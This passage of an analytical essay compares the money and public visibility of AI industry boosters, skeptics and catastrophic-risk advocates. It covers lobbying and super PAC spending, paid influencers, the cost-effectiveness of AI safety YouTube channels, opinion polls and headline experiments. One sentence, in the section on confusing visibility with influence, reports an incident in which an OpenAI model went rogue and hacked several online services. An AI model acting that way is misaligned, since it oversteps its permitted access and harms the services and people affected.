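It is more useful to compare a guest list with what its organizers said they wanted. Clifford planned a rough split between ministers, company heads, academics and civil society, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). That would have given academics and civil society about half the places and companies about a quarter. On the published list of 120 governments and organizations, academia and civil society made up 38 percent and industry 33 percent. Companies therefore had a larger share than planned, at least by number of organizations.

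The case for balancing the camps is strongest when a public body is considering the question that divides them. A hearing on copyright doesn't need a risk advocate. But whether AI could cause a catastrophe depends partly on how capable it will become, so the eighth forum would have informed senators better if at least one guest had doubted that AI would become capable enough to cause one.

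## Comparing the money behind each camp and the reach it buys

Sponsorship and travel costs influence who appears at conferences, and money affects the other kinds of visibility too. AI companies pay for lobbyists, advertisements and influencers. Philanthropists fund research and videos about AI risk, and some writers live on payments from their readers. Only part of this money puts an argument before the public. Lobbyists talk to officials in private, and a research grant may fund papers that a few hundred specialists read. A researcher comparing the camps needs to know both the size of each sum and what it bought.

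### Lobbying and election money

Companies that lobby the US government must report their spending every quarter. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million between them in the third quarter of 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. They had spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. In the first half of 2026, Google spent about $6.5 million, Microsoft about $5 million, Anthropic $3.53 million and OpenAI $2.22 million, according to *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, digi.no's Norwegian summary of a Financial Times article.

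Issue One's *Big Tech Injects Huge Sums Into Influence Operations* (2026) counted $20 million in first-quarter lobbying by 11 technology, social media and AI companies and their trade associations. That total includes lobbying on all subjects, and some of the larger companies' lobbying has nothing to do with AI.

Published totals for the same quarter can also disagree. POGO's growth rate implies that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic spent $3.17 million together and that Anthropic alone outspent Nvidia. For both sources to be right, Nvidia must have spent about $2.9 million and Anthropic more than that, which would leave almost nothing for OpenAI. Growth estimates are more reliable when the figures for both quarters come from one source or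 directly from the filings.

Election donations are much larger. AI developers, executives and investors gave over $180 million to political groups ahead of the November 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). The money went to super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections, and "dark money" groups, which don't disclose their donors.

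The super PACs' recorded spending is lower. White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) puts spending by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs at $250 million and crypto's share at $170 million, which leaves about $80 million for AI. Other figures suggest this is roughly right. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that the two leading AI networks, Leading the Future and Public First, spent $50.7 million on the primaries. Leading the Future had also spent $7.4 million on general-election races by October 26, according to *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of Sledge's article. The total of about $58 million excludes Public First's general-election spending, any other AI committees and the last week of the campaign.

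Donations should not be added to spending. White's tracker, *Tech Influence Watch*, warns that contributions, PAC funds and PAC spending are the same money at three stages. Adding the $180 million in gifts, the $80 million in spending and the $34 million that Leading the Future still held in October would give $294 million and count many of the dollars twice. Two other published figures cover more than AI. The tracker's headline figure of $526.6 million in contributions includes crypto, and the $517 million in Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* is for corporations in general.

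Super PACs spend heavily on advertising, so their money buys more public visibility than lobbying money does. But an AI committee can attack a candidate over something unrelated to AI, so somebody has to watch the advertisements to see whether they mention AI at all. The filings may not help much, because Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog alleges broke disclosure rules.

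The money can also raise the visibility of the people it opposes. The two networks spent $21.3 million, or 42 percent of their primary spending, for or against one candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in the New York legislature. Bores lost, but he told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI."

### Advertising and paid influencers

The clearest case of industry money for public argument is Build American AI, a nonprofit in the same network as Leading the Future. Ecarma (2026), in *The propaganda campaign to convince you to love data centers*, reported that the group was spending tens of millions of dollars to win voters over to data centers and had said it held $50 million in cash. The group had not yet spent that cash, so the figure shows how much it could still spend rather than what it had already bought.

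Payments to influencers are harder to trace. According to Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, over 80 influencers on X have "likely" taken money to promote mostly pro-industry articles, including some that defended chip sales to China or attacked "AI doomers". The campaigns ran for more than a year, apparently through a marketing company called Urban Legend. Most of the posts didn't mention payment, but one was labeled as an advertisement and named Build American AI.

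Most of these payments are only likely, because they were inferred by Model Republic's publisher, the Midas Project, which is a critic of AI companies. Radauskas (2026), in *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia's China chip sales while attacking AI critics*, states the payments as fact in the headline but as an allegation in the summary, which is the safer wording.

Campaigns like this would distort the counts in earlier sections, because 80 accounts sharing one article look like 80 people who each decided it was worth reading. A researcher can look for accounts that share the same link within a few days, use similar wording and rarely discuss the subject otherwise, then report the counts with and without them. Posts that attack "doomers" also complicate the counts, since the industry pays for them but they make catastrophic-risk advocates more visible.

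### Grants for warning about catastrophe

Much of the philanthropic money comes from donors connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, says these donors have put hundreds of millions of dollars into AI safety. It also says the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, received more than half a billion dollars through a cryptocurrency donation in 2021.

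These sums are mostly general budgets. By Weiss-Blatt's own account, the hundreds of millions paid for think tanks, research grants, scholarships and retreats. Some think-tank reports end up in the news, but funding a machine-learning student's scholarship doesn't put an argument before the public.

Funding for public argument is easier to trace on YouTube. *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025), by Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen, collects the costs of channels that explain AI risk. Chen's organization, Manifund, raises money for such videos, which gave him a stake in the subject but also good access to the people who make them. Rational Animations, which makes animated explainers, had received $4,395,132 in grants. One video by AI in Context, a channel run by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, cost about $126,000, of which $75,200 was staff time.

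Abramovitch first estimated Rational Animations' funding from public grant records. He found $2.785 million from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and $400,000 from a fund backed by the crypto entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, then added about 10 percent for grants he had missed, which brought the total to $3.5 million. The channel's own figure was a quarter higher, so a total estimated this way should be treated as a minimum.

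Grants for journalism, such as Coefficient Giving's support for the Tarbell Center, belong in a separate row, because a reporter with a grant may end up criticizing the risk advocates. Grants to critics of present harms, such as Gebru's institute DAIR, also need their own row. The researcher can look for grants in funders' databases and US nonprofits' tax returns. Many grants are for general support and don't state a share for publicity, so the researcher can report a range, from only the grants labeled as communications to the whole budget.

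### Living on readers, viewers and salaries

No public filing shows the income of independent commentators. A researcher could work out Zitron's subscription revenue from his number of paying subscribers, but book advances are usually private. Salaries at American state universities are often public, but they pay for teaching and research, so it would make little sense to count Bender's whole salary as money behind AI skepticism.

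Video income is better documented because creators discuss it. Drew Spartz, whose channel AI Species covers AI risk, gave figures in the comments on *Early work on ”GiveWell for AI Safety”*, the Effective Altruism Forum version of Abramovitch and Chen's study. He wrote that YouTube's advertising pays roughly $3 to $10 per thousand views for long videos, and that sponsors typically pay five to ten times as much. He estimated that a video with a million views could earn $30,000 to $70,000. At that rate, the $126,000 video by AI in Context would need about 1.8 to 4.2 million views to cover its cost.

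Writers who are independent of companies and foundations can still have a financial reason to stick to their position. People who subscribe to a newsletter because it says AI is a bubble may cancel if the writer changes his mind, and a channel that grew by warning of extinction has the same problem. A visibility study should still separate this funding from sponsorship, because subscribers pay for an argument they want to hear, while advertisers pay to reach people who didn't ask for it.

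### Money that crosses the lines

"Industry" and "booster" are different categories in the funding data, as they were in the news counts. Amodei gave $1 million to Public First, which says it favors tighter regulation than Leading the Future does. Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on condition that the money not be spent on elections. Leading the Future's backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and investors in OpenAI.

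Campaign Legal Center's $180 million includes gifts from both sides. That is reasonable for a group concerned about corporate power in elections, but it means the total doesn't measure what boosters alone spend. POGO's lobbying total has the same problem because it includes Anthropic. Sledge's $50.7 million combines the two rival networks, so it can't be used to compare them.

Classifying payments by what the recipient argues, rather than by donor, would fix most of this. Support for regulation still isn't enough to put someone in the risk camp, so only the money Public First spends on advertisements that mention catastrophe would count there.

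### Did philanthropy manufacture the alarm?

Weiss-Blatt argues that the media's "mass hysteria" about AI in 2023 had backers whom reporters rarely mentioned. She names the billionaires Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, and also Bankman-Fried, and says the three are responsible for the spread of hundreds of organizations devoted to existential risk. She wants journalists to ask who pays whenever somebody warns of an AI apocalypse.

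The usual reply is that industry spends far more. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability", and cited the companies' lobbying and campaign donations.

Either side can win by choosing its figures:

| Money | Amount | When | Does it pay for public argument? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift to the Future of Life Institute | Over $500 million | 2021 | Partly, over many years |
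| AI industry gifts to political groups, both sides | Over $180 million | Before the 2026 midterms | Partly |
| AI super PAC spending, both sides | About $80 million | 2026 midterms | Largely, though not always about AI |
| Build American AI's cash | $50 million | September 2026 | Yes, once spent |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia lobbying | About $7.5 million | Third quarter of 2026 | No |
| Rational Animations' grants | $4.4 million | Up to September 2025 | Yes |

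The first row alone is nearly three times the second, but that doesn't necessarily refute Steinhauser, because a gift from 2021 may pay for decades of work, while the political money was for one election. The fairest comparison in the table is between the sums for persuading the public. Abramovitch says that Rational Animations spent more than all the other channels in his study combined, so all the channels, including Rational Animations, have cost less than $8.8 million in total since they began. Build American AI had more than five times that in the bank. Books, podcasts and advertising campaigns about AI risk would add to the philanthropic side, so the true ratio is probably smaller.

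Industry has more money in American politics, but Steinhauser is wrong that it has "all of the money." Anthropic spent more on lobbying than OpenAI in the first half of 2026, and POGO itself points out that some companies favor more oversight.

His reply also has a problem with dates. The alarm that Weiss-Blatt describes peaked in 2023. Campaign Legal Center says the AI industry's heavy political spending began in late 2024, and Leading the Future began in August 2025. Large industry budgets in 2026 can't show that philanthropy had little to do with the headlines in 2023.

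The better objections to her charge come from the events of 2023. Newspapers had their own reasons to print warnings. She reports that the Guardian's piece on worst-case scenarios drew five times as many readers as its piece on best cases, and that an essay on "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the Financial Times website the day it appeared. Some of the most effective warnings also came from people who didn't need these donors to make them famous. Hinton had worked at Google, and Altman and Hassabis, who signed the statement on extinction, ran AI companies. Philanthropy still played a part, since a nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, organized that statement.

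"Manufactured" also implies that the donors created the belief. Yudkowsky co-founded his research institute in 2000, long before Moskovitz or Bankman-Fried had any money to give. More plausibly, the money let people who were already worried work on the problem full time and hire staff to publicize it.

The alarm may also have been less dominant than Weiss-Blatt suggests. She cites an analysis of British headlines from early 2023 in which only 13 percent were about positive uses of AI. The rest were not necessarily about extinction, and the 27-country study described earlier found existential risk in only 2 or 3 percent of AI articles from 2022 to 2024. A few front-page stories can have more influence than that percentage implies, but it suggests that doomsday stories did not dominate the press.

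The funding figures therefore support her request for disclosure much better than her account of what caused the coverage. A researcher could test that account by counting how many of the people quoted in 2023 news articles warning of extinction had received grants before they spoke. If most had, her account would be stronger. It would be stronger still if coverage of them rose after the grants while coverage of similar people without grants did not.

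### How many minutes does a dollar buy?

Spending shows what a camp put in. Abramovitch wanted to know what donors got for it, and chose the viewer-minute as his unit. One viewer-minute is one minute of a video watched by one person, so a thousand people who each watch six minutes produce 6,000. He then adjusted the minutes for quality:

adjusted viewer-minutes = views × length × share watched × audience quality × fidelity × alignment of message

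The first three terms measure viewing. A script collected the views and length of each video, and Abramovitch assumed that people watched 33 percent of it unless the creator sent real data. The other three are judgments:

- **Audience quality** starts at 1 for a random person anywhere in the world and rises for viewers who have more influence or resources. Most values should fall between 1 and 10, but an audience consisting only of the US president might get a billion.
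- **Fidelity** is how well the video gets across an important message, compared with an average video by Robert Miles, one of the first people to explain AI safety on YouTube. If a donor would swap five minutes of a video for one minute of Miles, its fidelity is one-fifth.
- **Alignment of message** runs from 1, for exactly what the donor wants to say, to −1 for the opposite.

Miles's channel shows how it works. Abramovitch estimated 31.6 million viewer-minutes and a cost of $1 million, based on ten years at $100,000 a year:

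31.6 million ÷ $1 million = about 32 viewer-minutes per dollar

He gave Miles a combined quality weight of 12, which raises the result to about 380. He found that good channels generally produce 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar.

For comparison, he calculated how much viewing time a donor could buy directly. A 30-second advertisement during the 2025 Super Bowl would have cost $8 million and reached 120 million Americans. That is 60 million viewer-minutes, or 7.5 per dollar, which he rounded to 8. He then multiplied by 3 because the audience was mostly American, and got 24. Ordinary YouTube advertising buys about 8 minutes per dollar, and paying people the world's average hourly income to watch would buy 10.

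Much of the gap between the videos and the Super Bowl comes from the weights. Miles's channel does about four times as well as the advertisement before weighting and about sixteen times as well after. The weight of 3 for Americans is also debatable. In the forum discussion, Abramovitch suggested income as a rough guide to audience quality and calculated that it would put the average American at about 7, which would raise the Super Bowl's score from 24 to more than 50. None of these comparisons includes the cost of making the advertisement, which would lower its score.

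The weights suit a donor who has already chosen a message. A researcher can't use them to compare the camps, because a catastrophic-risk donor would give an Andreessen interview an alignment of −1 and an industry promoter would give it 1. The comparison should drop all three weights and report viewer-minutes per dollar.

### The creators' corrections

Even the plain figure turned out to be uncertain. Miles replied that his channel had 46.4 million minutes of watch time and that his grants came to only about $300,000, according to an AI research tool he had asked to add them up. He also pointed out that his appearances on Computerphile, a popular computing channel, had brought another 97 million or so. One reply explained that the $1 million was meant to include the value of his unpaid time. The choices change the answer fifteenfold:

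| What counts as viewing | What counts as cost | Viewer-minutes per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate for his channel, 31.6 million | $1 million, including unpaid time | 32 |
| His own data for his channel, 46.4 million | $1 million, including unpaid time | 46 |
| His own data for his channel, 46.4 million | $300,000 in grants | 155 |
| Channel and Computerphile, 143.7 million | $300,000 in grants | 479 |

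The last row is too high, since somebody else paid to run Computerphile and build its audience. Some of Miles's grant money went to projects other than videos, which would make the third row too low. The second row is the most consistent of the four, though its cost is a guess.

Michaël Trazzi, who interviews AI researchers and posts short clips on TikTok, objected more strongly. He said the study had underestimated viewing of his clips by a factor of ten and put the cost of his work at $24,000 instead of $8,000. He wrote that using his numbers raised his score from 18 to 389.

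Abramovitch defended the cost estimate and thought it should be $26,000, because Trazzi had been posting for 13 weeks and had asked donors for $2,000 a week. The study counted everyone's unpaid time, since creators could otherwise improve their scores by not paying themselves. Abramovitch said he had asked Trazzi for minutes watched but received view counts, so he had to estimate the minutes. Trazzi replied that the request came on the day of planned publication, when he was away from his computer. He accepted the $26,000 figure and supplied a total of 4.15 million minutes, or 160 per dollar.

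Trazzi at first called 18 and 389 quality-adjusted scores, but he later gave the 18 as plain viewer-minutes per dollar, and the arithmetic agrees. The two men's weights therefore still have to be applied to the 160:

| Weights for the TikTok clips | Combined weight | Adjusted minutes per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Abramovitch's | About 0.1 | 16 |
| Trazzi's first version | 3 × 0.9 × 0.75 = 2.0 | About 320 |
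| Trazzi's revised version | 3 × 0.45 × 0.75 = 1.0 | About 160 |

The score still varies twentyfold even when the minutes and the cost are agreed. Trazzi halved his fidelity weight after another commenter doubted that people idly scrolling TikTok could take in so much, and after he noticed that Abramovitch gave a respected podcast only 0.5. Abramovitch replied that the clips were excerpts from other people's podcasts and didn't get a message across well. He encouraged people to use their own weights, and said that creators in general had wanted him to use whichever method gave them better numbers.

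Trazzi was right about the viewing data, and Abramovitch was right about unpaid time. Both had thin evidence for their weights. Trazzi was scoring his own work. Abramovitch gave Miles a high audience weight partly because about 50 people named Miles when asked about AI safety YouTubers. Abramovitch met nearly all of them at a shared workspace and a social evening in San Francisco. Trazzi suggested that people think of Miles first because he started first.

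### Minutes, views or actions

Another commenter, Michael Dickens, doubted that the hundredth minute someone watches matters as much as the first. He ranked the channels by views per dollar instead, and Trazzi's TikTok clips came first with 217, followed by AI in Context with 36 and AI Species with 35. Miles had 7 and Rational Animations 5. The Future of Life Institute's podcast also scored 35, but only because the study had divided the views of the institute's whole channel by the cost of the podcast. Trazzi counted about 1 million views for the podcast alone, which would give it 2 views per dollar.

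Abramovitch defended using minutes by arguing that people rarely act on a video of under a minute. A comparison of visibility should report both views and minutes, because views better reflect how many times people encountered an argument, while minutes better reflect how much of it they heard.

Assuming that viewers watch a third of every video favors long videos over short ones. Trazzi reported that viewers watched about 40 percent of a good 12-minute video of his but only 12 percent of his most popular podcasts. A two-hour podcast with 10,000 views would get 400,000 viewer-minutes if viewers watched a third of it, but 144,000 if they watched 12 percent. He also suspected that some podcasts had bought many of their views through advertising, because they had far fewer likes than usual for their audience. Abramovitch didn't mind, since the advertising is included in the costs, but it matters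 when measuring visibility because any such views were paid for.

In a longer response, *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, Trazzi (2025) proposed counting the actions viewers take. A small channel called Siliconversations urged its audience to email their representatives about AI, which led to over 2,000 emails from about 80,000 views, a rate of about 2.5 percent. A video that Rational Animations made with the campaign group ControlAI had 1.4 million views but led to many fewer emails, according to people Trazzi spoke to. It would have needed 35,000 emails to match the smaller channel's rate. The measure favors videos that ask for something quick, as Trazzi partly conceded when he noted that a career change may take years. It is also a poor measure of visibility, on which the Rational Animations video was well ahead.

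News coverage can be cheap by the same standard. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that places articles about AI risk in newspapers and magazines, estimated 254 minutes of reading per dollar, with no adjustment for quality. He based this mostly on circulation figures and thought his estimates of views might be high. The estimate counts only the group's spending, although the publications paid most of the cost, including their own staff and printing.

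All these figures describe projects that survived long enough to be studied. One commenter noted that a donor estimating the return on funding new channels would have to include those that collapsed or never found an audience. Their costs would lower the average return, and hardly anyone would think to list those channels.

### When a voice makes a profit

Abramovitch subtracted each channel's revenue from its costs. This works for a channel that lives mainly on donations, but he admitted that Cognitive Revolution, an interview podcast, "somewhat breaks my formulas". He put its costs over two years at $750,000 and its revenue from sponsors and YouTube at $500,000. The table below uses that cost and an invented audience of 20 million viewer-minutes:

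| Revenue | Net cost | Viewer-minutes per net dollar |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $750,000 | 27 |
| $500,000 | $250,000 | 80 |
| $740,000 | $10,000 | 2,000 |
| $750,000 | $0 | No answer |
| $800,000 | −$50,000 | −400 |

The audience is the same in every row. As revenue approaches cost, the score rises sharply, and a small accounting error can change it greatly. Once the podcast makes a profit, the score turns negative, even though the podcast reaches the same people without needing a donor.

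Many of the people being compared have no net cost by which to divide their reach. A skeptic's subscribers may cover his costs, and a company head's product launches may bring in customers as well as headlines, making the publicity a by-product of sales. Ranking these people by reach per dollar against a channel that depends on grants would mostly show differences in how they are funded.

Using total costs, before subtracting revenue, keeps the ratio meaningful. Cognitive Revolution would get 27 minutes per dollar in every row of the table, and a second column could show what share of the cost came from audiences, sponsors, donors and employers. A donor deciding whether to support a profitable podcast needs to know how much extra viewing an extra dollar would bring. Abramovitch acknowledged that his figures, which are averages over past spending, don't show this. If the host would have made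 the same episodes anyway, the extra dollar adds no viewing, even when the average is high.

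## Judging what visibility shows about influence

A donor can use viewer-minutes per dollar to see how much viewing a grant bought, but most people who pay for publicity want influence. Every count described so far measures only how much exposure an argument gets.

### The steps between being seen and having an effect

An argument usually affects policy in stages. People come across it, pay attention to it, change their minds and act, and then officials respond.

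| Step | Evidence needed | What a visibility count leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Surveys or records of who came across the argument | How many different people saw it, and who they were |
| Attention | Viewing time, or questions about what people remember | Whether anyone took it in |
| Belief | Answers from similar people who did and didn't see it | Whether minds changed, and in which direction |
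| Action | Emails to officials, votes, donations, purchases | Whether anyone acted on the belief |
| Policy | Drafts, citations, testimony, interviews with officials | Whether officials would have decided the same thing anyway |

Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center, a polling organization, told 80,000 Hours that 95 percent of US adults had heard at least a little about AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked people that summer how much they had heard, read or seen about AI. Neither result shows whose arguments people had heard. A researcher could follow the Annenberg question by asking people to describe an argument they remember and say who made it.

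The camp that leads at one step can fall behind at the next, as in this invented comparison:

| | Television interview with a booster | Newsletter by a skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | 2,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Took in the argument | 200,000 (10%) | 12,000 (60%) |
| Changed their minds | 1,000 (0.5%) | 600 (5%) |
| Wrote to a legislator | 10 (1%) | 30 (5%) |

The interview has 100 times the audience and changes more minds, but the newsletter leads to three times as many letters. A visibility count measures only audience size, the first row. The percentages in the other rows are much harder to measure, and 5 percent may be too high for the newsletter, since most of a skeptic's subscribers presumably agreed with him already.

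### How visibility and influence get confused

**Influence can cause visibility because journalists report what governments discuss.** *Big bang, low bar*, an article on risk assessment, notes that the question of extinction had come up in the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament before the Bletchley Park summit in 2023. Someone who found many articles about Hinton and Bengio from the weeks around the summit might conclude that the press had put extinction on the political agenda, even though officials' interest had led to the articles.

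Data on audiences have the same problem. The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults. Respondents who were content for advanced AI to go ahead under current conditions were more likely than others to get their information from AI companies. The companies may have persuaded them, or they may have followed the companies because they already liked the technology.

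**One event can raise both risk advocates' visibility and public concern.** In August 2026 TechSpot mentioned an earlier incident in which an OpenAI model had gone rogue and hacked several online services, including Hugging Face. An incident like that prompts reporters to call risk advocates, and it gives the public a reason to worry even if no reporter calls them. Mentions of risk advocates and public concern would then rise together, though neither had caused the other.

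**Share of voice counts hostile attention the same as approval.** Verasight's *Americans have a negative view of Elon Musk* (2026) reports that only 2 percent of American adults were unfamiliar with Musk in April 2026, but 47 percent viewed him unfavorably and 34 percent favorably. Mentions of him add as much to share of voice as mentions of anyone else, although some listeners may take a warning about AI less seriously because it comes from him.

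### What Americans thought of AI in 2026

Polls measure belief directly, but the wording has a large effect on the result:

| Survey | Question about AI | Negative | Both or equal | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | More concerned or excited about its growing use in daily life? | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Pew, February | Effect on society over 20 years? | 40% | 31% | 16% |
| Pew, February | Effect on you over 20 years? | 31% | 27% | 23% |
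| Gallup, 2026 | More harm or more good? | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Navigator, October | Favorable or unfavorable? | 45% | – | 46% |

The first row comes from *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026), and the next two come from *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive answers in all of them, though many people choose a middle answer if the survey offers one. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) is an exception to this pattern, but only by one point. Answers also depend on which use of AI people have in mind. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Americans saw more harm than good from AI in education but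 were divided about health care.

The trends also differ. In Pew's surveys, the share of people more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023 and has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent in 2026. In 2025, a booster could have cited Gallup as proof that the public was coming round to AI, and a critic could have cited Pew to dispute it.

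### Did skeptics persuade people, or did promotion fail?

Boosters have had the larger reach on most measures. Industry is the largest group of sources in most news counts, and videos that adopt AI outnumber those that resist it by about 3 to 1. The public is still wary, but that does not by itself show that the critics persuaded people or that the industry failed to.

Huang preferred the first explanation. In January 2026 he blamed the backlash on "doomers" pushing a negative narrative, according to Futurism. Tangermann (2026) preferred the second, arguing in *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image So Badly* that the industry had bungled an easy story and that people trust AI less the more they see of it.

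Pew's figures fit neither account well. The share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33 percent in 2024 to 49 percent in early 2026, though the question changed slightly. If seeing more of AI made people distrust it, concern should have risen noticeably, but it went from 51 to 52 percent. Huang would have to explain why concern stayed near its 2023 level through three more years of warnings from risk advocates.

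Although the total was steady, concern moved in opposite directions in two age groups. Between 2023 and 2026, it rose from 42 to 55 percent among adults under 30 and fell from 59 to 47 percent among those aged 50 to 64. A message that reached everyone equally is unlikely to have caused both changes. The two groups may have heard different arguments, or younger adults may be reacting to their own job prospects. The share of adults under 30 who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61 percent in 2024 to 73 percent.

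A better reason not to credit capability skeptics with the public's mood is that disliking AI and thinking it weak are different beliefs. Gallup also asked whether AI does various tasks better than people, worse, or about as well. Americans still thought AI was worse at every task the survey covered in both 2023 and 2026, which is close to the skeptics' view. But the share who thought so had fallen by seven points for driving a car, six for financial advice and five for medical advice. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 75 percent expected someone to develop AI that works as well as skilled human experts. The public has therefore moved slightly away from the skeptics' main claim without coming to like AI any more.

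Whether promotion failed depends partly on its purpose. Companies that wanted customers have gained them, and 30 percent of adults told Pew that chatbots help their productivity, while 5 percent said the opposite. Nobody knows what public opinion would be if boosters had stayed silent, but it might be worse. Some of the industry's own publicity is also alarming. Amodei keeps warning about unemployment, and 71 percent of adults now expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. According to Axios, Altman said that such "doomerism" hasn't helped.

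Party politics is another possible explanation, and it doesn't depend on any of the camps. In the annual Axios Harris reputation poll, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026 (Axios, 2026). The presidency had changed parties in between. Some Democrats may have turned against AI companies because of the companies' ties to the new administration, without hearing any new argument about AI.

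### Whom the public recognizes and trusts

The table below compares each man's news coverage with his name recognition in Verasight's April 2026 survey of 2,000 adults. The first column gives his share in CARMA's ranking for the first half of 2026. The other figures come from Verasight's page on Musk and from its *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (2026), *Half of Americans don't know who Dario Amodei is* and *Many Americans don't know who Jensen Huang is*.

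| | Share of news attention | Not familiar | Favorable | Unfavorable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | 30% | 2% | 34% | 47% |
| Altman | 28% | 31% | 18% | 28% |
| Amodei | 17% | 50% | 12% | 13% |
| Huang | 10% | 45% | 18% | 12% |

Altman had almost as much coverage as Musk, but 31 percent of Americans did not know who he was. Amodei had more coverage than Huang but was less well known. CARMA's figures are international, which may explain part of the difference between coverage and recognition. Recognition, like a follower count, also builds up over years, so a few months of heavy coverage add little to it.

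People can recognize a name without knowing what the person argues. Some may know Amodei only from Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, one of the headline stories that Alvarez, Clark and Halsey mention in *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* (2026).

The answer options also affect these figures. In January 2026 the Tech Oversight Project (2026), an advocacy group, published a poll in which 44 percent answered "don't know/no opinion" about Altman. Verasight's poll three months later had a separate "neither" option, which another 24 percent chose, so its lower figure of 31 percent doesn't mean that he had become better known. The two answers together come to 55 percent.

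A poll that doesn't let people say they have never heard of someone can make an unfamiliar person look distrusted. In August 2026, CNBC and Generation Lab asked adults aged 18 to 34 which executives they trusted to act responsibly on AI. TechSpot reported that 31 percent trusted Altman, 30 percent Musk and 24 percent Amodei. Wilkins (2026) reported in *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* that 69 percent didn't trust Altman and 70 percent didn't trust Musk. Each executive's two figures add up to 100, so the poll apparently didn't offer that option. Amodei's low score may partly reflect how few people know him. In Verasight's survey, 48 percent of people with an opinion of him liked him, compared with 42 percent for Musk and 39 percent for Altman, though that survey covered all ages and didn't ask about trust.

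All these polls are about executives, so they can't be used to compare the camps. A better poll would add Marcus, Bender, Hinton and Yudkowsky, along with an invented name. If 8 percent of people claim to know the invented person, much of a skeptic's 12 percent may be false recognition too. The closest existing evidence is about trust in types of people. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, AI researchers at universities were among the most trusted sources of guidance on AI safety, and one adult in five trusted nobody. Skeptics and risk advocates both have professors among them, so this result doesn't favor either camp.

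### Experiments with headlines

An experiment randomly assigns people to see different messages, so a difference between the groups afterwards is probably due to the message. Such experiments are a minority of studies of attitudes to AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 of these studies, of which nearly 60 percent relied on surveys and 12.4 percent on survey experiments.

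Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the objection that talk of extinction draws attention away from problems such as bias, misinformation and job losses. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people recruited online: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. In each experiment, one group read five headlines with short introductions about existential risk, another read about immediate harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the style would be the same across groups.

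Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely it was, and how large the impact would be. The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed the average rating compared with the control group:

| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| Capability to cause existential harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
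| Capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only three of these results stayed statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing: the +0.28 and +0.25 for existential harm, and the +0.18 for immediate harm. The headlines therefore affected belief about their own subject, but only slightly. The largest effect, 0.28, is 7 percent of the 4-point range of a 1-to-5 scale. Participants were also paid and answered in the same survey, so someone scrolling past one such headline on a phone would probably change less.

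The drop of 0.42 is the only sign of distraction, and it narrowly missed significance after the correction. Study 3 didn't reproduce it. The plausible range for that study, calculated from its published p-value, is roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which is evidence against a drop as large as 0.42 but doesn't rule out a small one. In all conditions of Study 3, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

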